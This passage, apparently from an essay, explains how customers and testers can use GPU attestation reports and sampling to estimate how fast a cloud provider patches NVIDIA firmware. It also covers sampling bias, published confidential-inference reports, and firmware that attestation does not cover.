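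Tests of one GPU give a range for how long the provider took to install a fix. Suppose NVIDIA releases a firmware fix on 1 March, and the tester sees a GPU with the old version on 10 March and with the new one on 24 March. The provider installed the fix between 9 and 23 days after its release. More frequent tests narrow the range. If the tester never sees the GPU again after 10 March, the tester knows only that the provider took more than nine days. Leaving that GPU out of the results would make the provider look faster than it was.

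The sample also limits what a tester can conclude about a fleet. If 5% of servers were unpatched, a random sample of 60 would have a 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, chance of including none of them. Finding all 60 patched would therefore be good evidence that fewer than about one in 20 servers lacked the fix, but it wouldn't rule out a few dozen unpatched machines in a fleet of several thousand. Testing 60 GPUs gives weaker evidence than testing 60 servers, because the eight GPUs on one board usually get their firmware at the same time.

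Machines rented for testing aren't a random sample of a provider's fleet. A provider can most easily update servers that nobody is using, and a new customer is likely to get one of those. Short tests may therefore make the fleet look better patched than it is. A dishonest provider could also recognise the tester's account and give it only updated machines. Long-term customers could correct for both problems by sharing reports from the VMs they already run.

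Confidential inference services could contribute too, since some users want proof of what software runs the model that receives their data. If a service publishes its signed reports, anyone can read the versions and check NVIDIA's signature. A summary with only "attestation passed" is of little use, because an old version can pass. A report without a nonce from the reader could be months old, so it proves only that the GPU ran that version at some time before publication. However, competitors could use the GPU certificates in published reports to count the service's machines.

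GPU attestation doesn't cover the HMC and BMC firmware, so even a large collection of reports would leave it out. For that firmware, customers could ask for a dated export from the provider's inventory system and check the VBIOS versions it lists against those in their own attestation reports. If the VBIOS versions didn't match, customers would have good reason to distrust the rest of the inventory.
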